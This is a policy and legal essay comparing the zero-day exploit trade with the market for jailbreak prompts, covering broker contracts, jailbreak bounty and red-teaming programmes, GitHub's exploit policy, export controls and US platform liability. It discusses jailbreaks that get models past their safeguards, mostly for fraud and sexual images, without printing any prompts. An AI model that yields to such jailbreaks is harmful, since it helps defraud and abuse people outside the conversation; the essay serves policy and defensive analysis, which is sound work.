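A recent criminal case shows how one broker guarded against buying exploits that fail or stop working. Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies, stole exploits from the company and sold them to the Russian broker Operation Zero. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that Williams signed a separate contract for each tool under a false name. The broker usually paid part of the price after testing the code, and the rest in instalments if it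 kept working. Under a June 2025 contract, the broker agreed to pay $300,000 at the start and make two later payments of $100,000. For another tool, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

When a buyer pays in instalments, the seller bears part of the risk that the exploit will be fixed. If that risk stays constant and exploits last $L$ months on average, the chance that one still works after $t$ months is $e^{-t/L}$. A $100,000 instalment due in three months therefore has an expected value of about $78,000 if exploits last a year on average, but only about $5,000 if they last a month. A jailbreak that the model maker might disable within weeks would likewise sell for little as a one-off, however well it works today.

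Contracts did less to protect exclusivity. Williams later discovered a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold, which suggests that Operation Zero had resold it. This was foreseeable, since Operation Zero openly advertises itself as a reseller, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

Advertised prices are partly publicity. In 2023, SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero was offering up to $20 million, several times its rivals' published maximums. Its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said the rivals probably paid more than their old lists showed. But at least some of the offers were genuine. Zetter notes that a $2 million contract Williams signed that December matched one of the broker's public offers.

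Criminal buyers have less information for judging whether an exploit works. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study of this year's underground zero-day listings by the Russian security company BI.ZONE. Some deals closed in under six hours, which leaves little time for testing. The study doesn't independently confirm the sellers' claims. According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77% of the advertised flaws never received a public description. Some of those may be real and unfixed, and others may never have existed. Fraud is also common among sellers of illicit chatbots.

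### How long exploits stay secret

The most cited estimates come from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), which analyzes 207 exploits that a private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws remained publicly unknown for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group was keeping secret.

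The two headline figures are less consistent than they seem. If every flaw had a constant 5.7% chance of becoming public each year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years. One likely reason for the difference is that 5.7% is the median of the yearly rates, and a few years with many disclosures would hardly change the median. The rate also depends on the period chosen. It was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

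Others report shorter lives or more rediscovery. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells exploits, put the average life at closer to one year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% across several products, with rates ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Many people search those products for flaws, whereas RAND's collection included software that attracts less attention.

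RAND's figures also don't measure how often a hostile spy agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, the risk that most worries critics of government stockpiles, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out. All these estimates are also old. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Flaws probably don't stay secret as long now as they did in RAND's data.

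### Where jailbreaks differ

| | Software exploit | Jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of discovery | Over 70% of RAND's exploits took a month or less to develop | Up to several hours for government experts in 2025; no market-wide figure |
| Exclusivity | Can last if the few people who have it use it carefully | Each use on a hosted model sends the maker a copy |
| Useful life | 6.9 years in RAND's data, about one year according to Brown | Up to most of a year for public prompts in 2023; no figure for private ones |
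| Independent rediscovery | 5.7% a year in RAND's data, 12.7% overall in Herr and colleagues' | No figure |
| Fix | Closes the flaw for everyone who installs the update | Reaches every user of a hosted model at once, but a reworded prompt may still work |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly people and companies that use the flawed software | Often people who have never used the model |

Jailbreak buyers have less reason than exploit buyers to pay for exclusivity, because each use of a jailbreak sends the full prompt to the model maker's servers. The company may still overlook it among millions of other messages. An exploit used against one phone may leave few traces, and the phone's maker may never see them. The exception is downloaded models, where a jailbreak can remain private.

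Fixes for software and for models also work differently. Companies that use a program have to install its updates, and many are slow to do so. TrendAI describes a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software that attackers started exploiting about a month after Ivanti fixed it in February 2025. A model maker doesn't have to wait for its customers to install an update, but it can't be sure that blocking one prompt has removed the underlying weakness.

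The missing rediscovery rate matters most for deciding whether to pay for reports. Buying a report and fixing the jailbreak protects against everyone who finds the same one independently, so it achieves much less if the supply is vast and people rarely find the same one twice. Bounty programmes could estimate the supply from duplicate reports. Suppose one group of testers finds 40 jailbreaks, another finds 50, and ten appear in both lists. If the groups worked independently and every jailbreak was equally easy to find, there would be about $40 \times 50 / 10 = 200$ in total. Some are much easier to find than others, so the true number would be higher. The company would also have to decide when two differently worded prompts count as the same jailbreak.

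AI companies have less incentive to pay for jailbreaks than software companies have to pay for exploits, because different people bear the harm. When a company's software lets attackers into its customers' networks, those customers will complain to the company. The victim of an AI-written scam is unlikely to know which model wrote it and probably isn't a customer of the company that made it.

### GitHub's rule on exploit code

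Sites that host exploits for research have faced a question similar to the one prompt platforms face now, which is whether to remove material that attackers could use. In March 2021 a security researcher posted a demonstration of an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and attackers were breaking in. GitHub removed the demonstration, citing its acceptable use policy. The Hacker News (2021) reported that the removal drew widespread criticism, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. SecurityWeek noted that GitHub had also removed exploits for other companies' products, which makes favouritism a less convincing explanation.

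In April 2021, GitHub asked for comments on a draft policy that, as quoted by SecurityWeek, banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". After a month of discussion, GitHub announced a more permissive version in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The new version explicitly allowed research that attackers could also use, because the earlier wording might have seemed hostile to such research. It also gave users a right to appeal.

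Under its current policy, GitHub assumes that people who post such research mean well. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", such as downtime or data loss. If attackers widely abuse the research by delivering it from GitHub, the company may restrict access, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It tries to keep these restrictions temporary and says they are not meant to purge every copy.

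The division between research and active attacks seems reasonable, but a jailbreak site couldn't adopt the policy unchanged, because the policy's definition of harm would leave out most of what people do with jailbreak prompts. A fake bank message or a sexual image of a classmate doesn't cause downtime or destroy data. The site would need to name harms to people, such as fraud and sexual abuse.

A prompt site would also struggle to tell when an attack was under way. GitHub can see when malware repeatedly downloads a file from its servers, but a fraudster needs to visit a prompt site only once to copy a prompt, and that visit looks like anyone else's. A ban on supporting active attacks would therefore rarely apply unless model makers told the site which prompts were being used for abuse.

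The argument for publication is also weaker for jailbreaks. Thousands of organisations ran Exchange, and a working demonstration could help them test their own servers and convince their managers that the fix was urgent. Someone who finds a jailbreak for a hosted model needs to tell only the company that runs it, because the public can't install a fix. Publication helps more when the same prompt works on downloaded models, because the firms that run them have to add their own protections.

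GitHub's policy also treats npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, as a place where people install and run code rather than study it. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak posted on a text archive with an explanation and a note of the affected models could qualify as research, but the same prompt would not if it served as the hidden instructions of a chatbot that visitors can use with one click. If abuse became widespread, the archive could require a login, as GitHub does, instead of removing the whole collection.

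### Paying people to report jailbreaks

Model makers have begun to buy some jailbreaks themselves. Ordinary security bounties covered problems such as stolen accounts and leaked data, and OpenAI's original 2023 programme excluded jailbreaks. The newer programmes are mostly for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole set of forbidden questions.

| Programme | Reward | Scope and terms |
|---|---|---|
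| Anthropic, May 2025 | Up to $25,000 | Universal jailbreaks of safeguards against helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; invited testers |
| OpenAI, July and August 2025 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, with a smaller prize for a less general one | Ten questions about biological or chemical dangers; selected testers; a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, answers and findings |
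| Mozilla's 0din, at its launch in 2024 | $500 to $15,000, depending on severity | Flaws in many companies' models, including jailbreaks |

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from offering rewards for jailbreaks. In the first test of a new set of safeguards, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months and found no universal jailbreak, despite a reward of up to $15,000. The safeguards also blocked many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised them. In February 2025 it invited the public to try to break the revised version, and 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

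That comes to about $15 per hour of participants' time, and most of them earned nothing. People who could earn more elsewhere evidently took part for other reasons, such as curiosity or recognition for beating the system. The hours are also a poor measure of how long a skilled criminal would need, because many participants were probably beginners and several people would have tried the same things.

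Anthropic and OpenAI offer $25,000 bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, so someone selling a prompt that writes phishing emails can't collect one, however well the prompt works. This narrow scope makes sense for a company that wants to prevent the worst outcomes first, but it means the programmes hardly compete with the ordinary trade in jailbreaks for fraud, malware and sexual images.

0din has a wider scope and resembles TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative, an older intermediary that buys flaws in many companies' software and reports them to the makers. Someone who finds a flaw can likewise go through 0din instead of dealing with each model maker separately. This is useful for jailbreaks because a prompt written for one model sometimes works on another.

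Secrecy agreements can keep testers from warning other companies about a jailbreak. A tester who has signed one with OpenAI, for example, may not be free to tell two rivals that the same method works on their models. Temporary secrecy gives OpenAI time to fix the problem, but the rivals can stay exposed if the secrecy is permanent.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a shared system for such cases. Testers would use a standard form to record the affected systems, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and its likely consequences. Model makers would run broad reporting programmes and promise not to sue or suspend testers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would then pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

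The promise of legal protection matters because testing a jailbreak usually breaks the model maker's terms of use. Without that promise, a careful tester may decide it is safer not to report a jailbreak. Some criminals would try to claim the same protection, so the rules would have to limit what testers may do with the model's answers and require them to report the jailbreak quickly.

A coordination centre would also create a new way for jailbreaks to leak. If 30 companies receive a working prompt and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 26%. The centre could reduce this risk by first sending a description and giving the full prompt only to companies whose models turned out to be vulnerable. The proposal would still help with a problem that no single model maker's bounty can solve. Moderators on prompt platforms could also use the channel to report suspicious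 prompts before deleting them.

### Do bounties attract would-be sellers?

A bounty programme might pay for a flaw that the finder would otherwise have sold to a broker or a criminal, or it might pay someone who would have reported the flaw for free. It is hard to tell these cases apart using the programme's data, because nobody records what the finder would have done without the money.

The available evidence suggests that most people who report software flaws don't respond strongly to the size of the reward. In *Hacking for good* (2021), Sridhar and Ng used data from the bounty company HackerOne to estimate that a 10% rise in rewards brought only 1% to 2% more reports. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling the reward would bring about 7% to 15% more. Many reporters therefore seem to have other motives, though the estimate provides little evidence about the few people with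 a multimillion-dollar exploit to sell.

For those people, the price gap is still large enough to matter. Crowdfense offers $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone attack, well above Apple's standard $2 million award, although Apple's bonuses can close most of the gap. Some finders would refuse to sell to a broker at any price, and others want public credit, which a broker can't give them. Many professional exploit developers are employees who can't send their work to Apple. Ablon reports that the research group in RAND's data had bought only 4% of its flaws from outsiders.

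Rewards have also attracted many less valuable reports. Apple limited the number of reports a researcher could have open after unchecked AI-generated findings filled its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Many of the automated submissions were invalid. GitHub responded to the same problem by creating separate public and private programmes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

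Jailbreak bounties could attract even more of these submissions, since a chatbot can produce hundreds of plausible prompts in minutes. A model maker can easily automate the first check by testing each prompt on a fixed set of questions and rejecting those that fail. Experts would still have to judge whether the answers are correct and dangerous.

On price alone, model makers are in a better position than Apple. The illicit chatbot service that Sophos examined was advertised on a forum for $35 to $75 a month, so a seller would need at least 334 monthly subscriptions at the higher price to take in $25,000. If model makers paid even a few thousand dollars for fraud jailbreaks, they could probably outbid much of the underground market. But the payments might also encourage people to mass-produce jailbreaks, and a seller could take the bounty and then sell a reworded version. The case for paying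 is therefore strongest when a report reveals a weakness the company can fix. A report that leads to a good fix is worth buying even from someone who would never have sold the jailbreak on the underground market.

### Export licences and sanctions

Governments have tried to control the exploit trade through export rules. In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added rules on "intrusion software", meaning software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections in order to take data or control the device. The rules covered systems for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Each member state then had to put the rules into its own law.

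Security researchers objected that the technology rule was far too broad. Explaining a flaw to a software company in another country might involve information the rule controlled, so a researcher could need an export licence to help fix it. The American draft of 2015 drew hundreds of critical comments, and the US government didn't adopt it. That year Hewlett-Packard, which then owned the Zero Day Initiative, withdrew from a Pwn2Own contest in Japan because of the legal complications.

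The members narrowed the rules in 2017, exempting information shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack and focusing the software controls more closely on tools for commanding intrusion software. The United States' own version took effect in 2022, with a general exception for many legitimate security exports. The revision addressed the researchers' main complaint, but a workable American rule came more than eight years after the first international one.

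The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, takes a less formal approach to commercial hacking tools. Its participants include governments, companies and researchers. In April 2025 an initial group of 21 states backed a voluntary code of practice on how governments should buy, use and regulate them. Governments are major customers, so they could influence brokers by refusing to buy from irresponsible ones. But the code gives little leverage over brokers that sell to states outside the process. Resellers make the problem harder because buyers and regulators may not know who supplied a tool. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls this opacity a "discernible gap in current policy frameworks".

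Sanctions can reach a named broker abroad. On 24 February 2026 the United States sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and several associates. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this as the first use of a law on stolen American trade secrets. Williams's guilty plea was also for stealing trade secrets. Neither law would apply to someone who writes a jailbreak prompt from scratch, since that person hasn't stolen anything.

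Licensing would suit jailbreaks even less. Wassenaar's controls generally exempt software and technology that is already public, so an author could avoid them by posting the prompt openly, which is what regulators should most want to prevent. Without that exemption, officials would have to decide which ordinary sentences count as controlled goods, and decide again whenever a model changed.

Jailbreaks also have too many authors for licensing to work, and few of them have a company that could apply for a licence. Writing an exploit for a current iPhone takes rare skill, and the buyers are mostly governments, whereas anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt into a message and send it abroad in seconds. Honest testers would be the most likely to apply, and they would have to wait for permission before warning a foreign model maker.

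Governments have a better chance of controlling businesses that sell jailbreaks as a service. Such a business has customers, payment accounts and usually a website, and it has to stay reachable to keep selling. Investigators can pursue the people who run it without classifying every prompt they use.

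## When a platform is liable under US law

American law makes it hard to sue a website over something a user posted, but a site can lose that protection as it gets more involved with the post. An earlier example described a listing site with a prompt that writes fake messages from a bank's fraud department. In this hypothetical case, the prompt is a jailbreak, and a stranger uses it to trick a bank customer out of $8,000. The customer can't find the stranger and sues the site. In the simplest version, the site only lists the prompt. In later versions it also ranks the prompt, takes a commission on it, edits it and finally runs it.

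### From listing to editing

The customer's first obstacle is Section 230, which was added to the Communications Act in 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, even if the service knew about the problem. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court protected AOL even though the plaintiff said it had been slow to remove false posts after he complained. A site that only lists the prompt would probably get the case dismissed early, even if it had ignored repeated warnings.

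Section 230 has exceptions. It doesn't limit federal criminal law, as the text in the U.S. Code makes clear, so prosecutors could charge the site's owner with helping a fraud if they could prove intent. In 2015 a federal jury convicted the founder of Silk Road, a darknet drug market, even though other people sold most of the drugs. (President Trump pardoned him ten years later.)

Section 230 also doesn't protect platforms from intellectual property claims, but courts disagree about which claims count. An actress suing over a LoRA of her face would probably rely on her right under state law to control commercial use of her likeness. The federal appeals court that covers Philadelphia counts that right as intellectual property, while the one that covers Los Angeles doesn't.

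If the site puts the fraud prompt at the top of its front page, Section 230 might not protect it. In Anderson v. TikTok, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's feed had recommended. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled in August 2024 that the recommendations were TikTok's own "expressive activity", according to Pospis Law's *3d Circuit Permits Lawsuit Against TikTok to Proceed; Section 230 Ruled Inapplicable*. Section 230 covers only other people's information, so it didn't bar the claim. Delehanty, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the ruling was wrong, but in October 2024 the full court declined to rehear the case.

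The Anderson judges suggested that the result might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching. On that reasoning, a prompt site would be least exposed to liability when a visitor searches for "jailbreak" and gets a list, and most exposed when staff choose a "prompt of the week". A front page ordered by votes, like JailbreakChat's, falls somewhere between, because the site chose to rank prompts by votes but its users cast them.

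Other courts have sided with the platforms. Midpage's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a case summary, cites a 2019 ruling from the New York federal appeals court that a platform keeps its protection when it recommends content. The disagreement is partly about a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated some curated feeds as speech protected by the First Amendment. The Anderson court inferred that if a feed is the platform's own speech, it can't also be somebody else's information. Rozenshtein (2024), in *Section 230 Isn't the First Amendment for the Internet*, objects that what the Constitution protects has no bearing on what Congress meant in 1996. That seems right, because a newspaper's choice of readers' letters is its own expression, but the readers still wrote the letters. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns that platforms may eventually win such cases on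 First Amendment grounds, but the cost of litigation would fall hardest on small ones. Most prompt sites are small.

Taking a commission does not by itself remove a platform's protection under Section 230, which has no exception for profit. But a court may treat processing a payment as the site's own conduct, separate from publishing the listing. In 2019 a federal court upheld a Santa Monica rule against processing bookings for unregistered holiday homes, because the rule concerned the bookings and the rental sites could still publish the listings. A state could perhaps ban the sale of certain prompts in the same way. A defrauded customer has no such law to rely on, and a claim that the site sold a dangerous text is largely about the text, so Section 230 may still protect the site.

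Editing users' content is riskier for a platform. Section 230 protects a service against claims over other people's content, but the statute counts anyone "responsible in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it (U.S. Code), which can include the site itself. In the leading case, from 2008, Roommates.com required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then filtered matches accordingly. The court held that a site loses its protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com kept its protection for an open-ended comment box.

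The judges gave the example of an editor who stays protected after fixing a user's spelling, but not after deleting the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", because that deletion creates the libel. By the same reasoning, our site should keep its protection if it corrects a typo in the fraud prompt. But if its staff rewrite the prompt because a model update has stopped it working, they have supplied the part that makes it harmful. Testing a prompt without changing it probably isn't enough to lose protection, since the site hasn't developed anything.

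Upload forms are harder to classify. A required field for "which safeguard does this get past?" resembles the Roommates.com questionnaire, because it makes users supply the information that leads others to the worst prompts. But asking about a safeguard isn't illegal, as the Roommates.com questions allegedly were. Losing Section 230 protection only means that the case can continue. Roommates.com eventually won, because the same court decided in 2012 that housing discrimination law didn't cover the choice of a roommate.

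### When the site runs the prompt

Once the site runs the prompt, it delivers a fake bank message written by a model rather than a user. The site's Section 230 defense is weakest here. EFF (2018), which strongly supports the law, acknowledged that courts let claims proceed when a platform directly helped create the harmful content. The site could reply that another company's model wrote the message and that the site only passed it along. That reply is reasonable if the site did nothing more, but weak if it also chose the model, added its own instructions and advertised answers without refusals. No federal appeals court seems to have decided how Section 230 applies to a chatbot's answers.

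A claimant can also sue over the site's design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after three young men died in a car going over 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as a product designer and their claim didn't depend on anything a user had posted. By analogy, a button that strips out a model maker's safety instructions is part of the site's design, while the wording of a listed prompt is content.

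That distinction has proved hard to apply. In 2025 the same court rejected design claims against the dating app Grindr because the alleged defects amounted to failing to control what users said to each other. In August 2026 it let lawsuits over addictive design proceed against Meta, TikTok and others despite their Section 230 defence (KPRC AM 950's *Appeals Court Allows Social Media Safety Lawsuits To Proceed*, 2026). A Los Angeles jury had already found against Meta and Google in one such case. Meta argued that Section 230 should cancel the verdict because the young woman in that case was addicted to other people's content (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Meta has also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling on similar claims (MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026).

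The first chatbot lawsuits bear more directly on hosted prompts. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the maker of Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company had not relied on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, even though users write the site's characters. It and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling, and it doesn't bind other judges. But it suggests that a site running a user's standing prompt can't count on avoiding liability by blaming the user.

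In Raine v. OpenAI, another case about a teenager's suicide, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that the boy had breached ChatGPT's terms by getting around its safeguards. If courts accept that defence, it will protect the model maker and make whoever supplied the jailbreak a more attractive target for lawsuits. Model makers may also try to shift the cost to users. *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Masnick, 2026) describes how xAI, facing claims over sexual images made with Grok, sued one of the chatbot's users over them in July.

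Congress could repeal Section 230. In December 2025, five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal the section two years after enactment so that people harmed online could sue, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2025). The *Sunset Section 230 Act* tracking page from the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group, lists no action on the bill since then. Two House bills would take effect sooner. Harriet Hageman's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) would end the protection after 31 December 2026, and Jimmy Patronis's *PROTECT Act* (2026) would repeal it outright. None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026.

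If Section 230 were repealed, a prompt marketplace that reads every prompt before sale might face more liability than one that reads none. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for users' posts partly because it moderated them, and Congress passed Section 230 largely in response.

### What the victim must still prove

If the customer gets past Section 230, the obvious claim is that the site aided and abetted the fraud. State law governs most such claims, and the tests vary, but the Supreme Court's decision in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) is the best guide to how demanding judges can be. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal terrorism statute that requires "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies knew the group was using their services and did too little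 to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the same services to everyone, their algorithms had matched all kinds of content with interested users, and nothing tied them closely to the attack.

The Court left room for liability when a supplier behaves unusually or sells something especially dangerous. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that kept mailing a small-town doctor far more morphine than the practice could have needed. In 2025 the Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit accusing American gun makers of knowingly supplying dealers who armed the cartels, again reasoning that a supplier isn't liable just because it knows in general that some customers will commit crimes.

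FlowGPT in 2023 looks much more like Twitter than the drug company, because jailbreaks were a small share of its prompts and it treated them much like any other upload. A shop that sells only fraud prompts, replaces them when they fail and answers buyers' questions about reaching more victims looks much closer to the drug company. The support messages would probably be the customer's best evidence, because they could show that the shop knew about a particular fraud and helped with it.

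The customer must also prove that the site caused the loss. New York's highest court dismissed lawsuits on this ground in November 2026. Survivors and relatives of people killed in the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo had sued social media companies, saying that addictive feeds helped radicalise the gunman. A lower appeals court had ruled for the companies under Section 230 (*Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, New York Appellate Division, 2025). The top court also ruled for them, by four votes to three, but mostly avoided the Section 230 question. It held that the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how Meta, Google and Reddit designed their platforms (Peltz, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, 2026).

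*NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) points to a footnote that limits the decision to cases where the design allegedly harmed the attacker, who then harmed others. The judge who cast the deciding vote stressed the gunman's long planning and said the design might well make a company liable to its own young users.

Our customer can argue foreseeability more easily, because fraud is the expected result of using a fraud prompt, while a massacre is an extraordinary result of using social media. In practice, it is hard to prove that this prompt led to this message. The stranger might have found the prompt elsewhere or written the message without it, and only a site that runs prompts is likely to have logged the message the customer received.

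Section 230 doesn't apply to copyright claims, which follow a separate line of Supreme Court cases. A claim might concern a LoRA that draws a film studio's character, or a prompt that gets a chatbot to reproduce a novel. In Grokster (2005), the Court held a file-sharing company liable because it had encouraged infringement, for example by courting users of the infringing service Napster. In Cox v. Sony, decided on 25 March 2026, it limited such liability to companies that induce infringement or whose service is "tailored" to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that record companies had won $1 billion from the internet provider Cox, which kept serving customers after repeated warnings that they were downloading music illegally. The Court reversed the verdict because knowing about infringement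 doesn't amount to intending it.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two, led by Justice Sotomayor, thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories of liability, including aiding and abetting. Sotomayor also warned that internet providers would have little reason left to follow the copyright statute's safe harbour, whose conditions include removing material on notice and cutting off repeat infringers. According to Ochoa in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the decision apparently rejected the older test, which combined knowledge with a material contribution to the infringement. A general image site that ignores a studio's complaints is therefore safer from liability than it was a year ago, provided it doesn't promote the infringing models.

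A commission could still make a marketplace liable under a separate rule, vicarious liability. This rule applies when a company profits directly from infringement and could have stopped it, even if the company didn't know about it. Cox had won on this claim because it charged every subscriber the same monthly fee whatever they downloaded, and the Court did not review that result. A marketplace that takes 20% of each sale and can delete any listing meets both conditions much more clearly, while a site that charges a flat subscription might not be liable.

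### When instructions lose protection

The site would also argue that the First Amendment protects prompts because they are text. American courts protect even speech that advocates crime, unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Practical instructions for committing a crime have less protection, but courts have rarely had to decide how much.

The best-known case is Rice v. Paladin. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a mail-order manual on contract killing. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin. To get an early ruling, Paladin accepted for the sake of argument that it had intended the book to help criminals. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the First Amendment didn't bar the suit, because selling detailed instructions with that intent amounts to aiding a crime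 rather than advocating one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Paladin settled in 1999 before trial.

Critics say that the outcome in Rice depended mostly on Paladin's concession. Few publishers will repeat it, and without it a jury would have to infer intent from the text and the advertising. In a 2005 article on crime-facilitating speech, the law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out that chemistry textbooks, crime novels and reports of security flaws can all help criminals, and that authors often know this without wanting it. He would mostly confine liability to speech aimed at people the speaker knows to be likely criminals, speech with almost no lawful use, and speech that risks extraordinarily serious harm. The Supreme Court has since given some support to Rice's basic idea, saying in United States v. Hansen (2023) that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful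 act has no protection.

A jailbreak archive with notes on which models fail would be safe from liability under either Rice or Volokh's version, except perhaps for prompts that help people make weapons of mass destruction. A shop that advertises "fake bank texts that get past every filter" has more or less made Paladin's concession in its advertising. The hard cases are sites like FlowGPT, where one uploader describes a prompt as an experiment and another offers nearly the same text for fraud.

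Prompts also differ from books because a buyer can use a prompt without learning anything from it. A reader of *Hit Man* had to understand the instructions and carry them out, whereas someone can paste in a jailbreak without reading it. This makes a prompt more like computer code. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting or linking to a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech but allowed the government more freedom to regulate what the code does. A court could treat a jailbreak the same way, although ordinary people can read a prompt and argue with it, which few can do with code.

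### A test for tools

The DVD case arose under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans trafficking in tools that get around digital locks on copyrighted works. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly to get around such a lock, if it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that, or if its supplier knowingly markets it for that purpose.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act doesn't fit most jailbreaks, because a safeguard against writing phishing emails doesn't protect anyone's copyrighted work. Microsoft still included a claim under the Act when it sued the resellers it calls Storm-2139. No court seems to have ruled on whether the Act covers jailbreak prompts in general. Congress could borrow the Act's three tests for a law against trafficking in jailbreaks.

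| Test | A shop selling fraud jailbreaks | A research archive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fails: sellers wrote the prompts to defeat safeguards | Also fails: it holds the same prompts |
| Other uses | Probably fails, since few buyers want them for testing | Many uses, but much of the research is unpaid and may not count as commercially significant |
| Marketing | Fails if it promises working jailbreaks | Passes if it describes the prompts for study and testing |

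The Act's version would ban the archive along with the shop, because failing any one test is enough. The archive would fail the purpose test, since a researcher's copy of a jailbreak has the same origin as a criminal's. A better version would ban a site only if it failed at least the second and third tests, and would count unpaid research as a legitimate use. The marketing test separates the two sites best, but it is also the easiest to evade, since a shop could rename itself an archive and add a disclaimer. A court would therefore need to look at what the site does, such as whether it has a button for running the prompts, promises replacements or takes payment for each working jailbreak.

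The 1998 Act shows what can happen to researchers when such a test is broad. In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues withdrew a paper on flaws in music protection after the recording industry threatened legal action, though they published it later that year. The same summer the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had spoken at a Las Vegas conference about his employer's software for unlocking e-books. A jury acquitted the employer in 2002. These cases don't show how much research the law prevented, because nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write.

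Regulators have since exempted good-faith security research from the ban on getting around locks, but they cannot exempt the distribution of tools. Under a similar law for AI, a tester could legally use a jailbreak while the archive that supplied it broke the law. Courts are unlikely to fix this on their own. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a broad First Amendment challenge to the Act by a cryptographer and a hardware engineer.

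That year the Copyright Office also considered a request for an exemption for people who get around an AI model's safeguards to study bias and other harms. It rejected the request, partly because the researchers' main problem was that companies could suspend their accounts for breaking the terms of use, which an exemption wouldn't prevent. Copyright law is therefore a doubtful explanation for any research that AI testers have avoided so far.

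### New duties for intermediaries

Lawmakers have moved faster on sexual images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of a person without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that provide a forum for user-made content have also had to accept removal requests from the people shown. They must remove the image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

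The removal duty covers images, not prompts or LoRAs. If a prompt's listing shows a fake nude of a real person as a sample, that person can have the sample removed, but the site may leave the prompt up. The Act's definition of an intimate image also requires nudity or sexual conduct, so the bikini pictures that people made from prompts shared on Reddit in 2025 would mostly not qualify.

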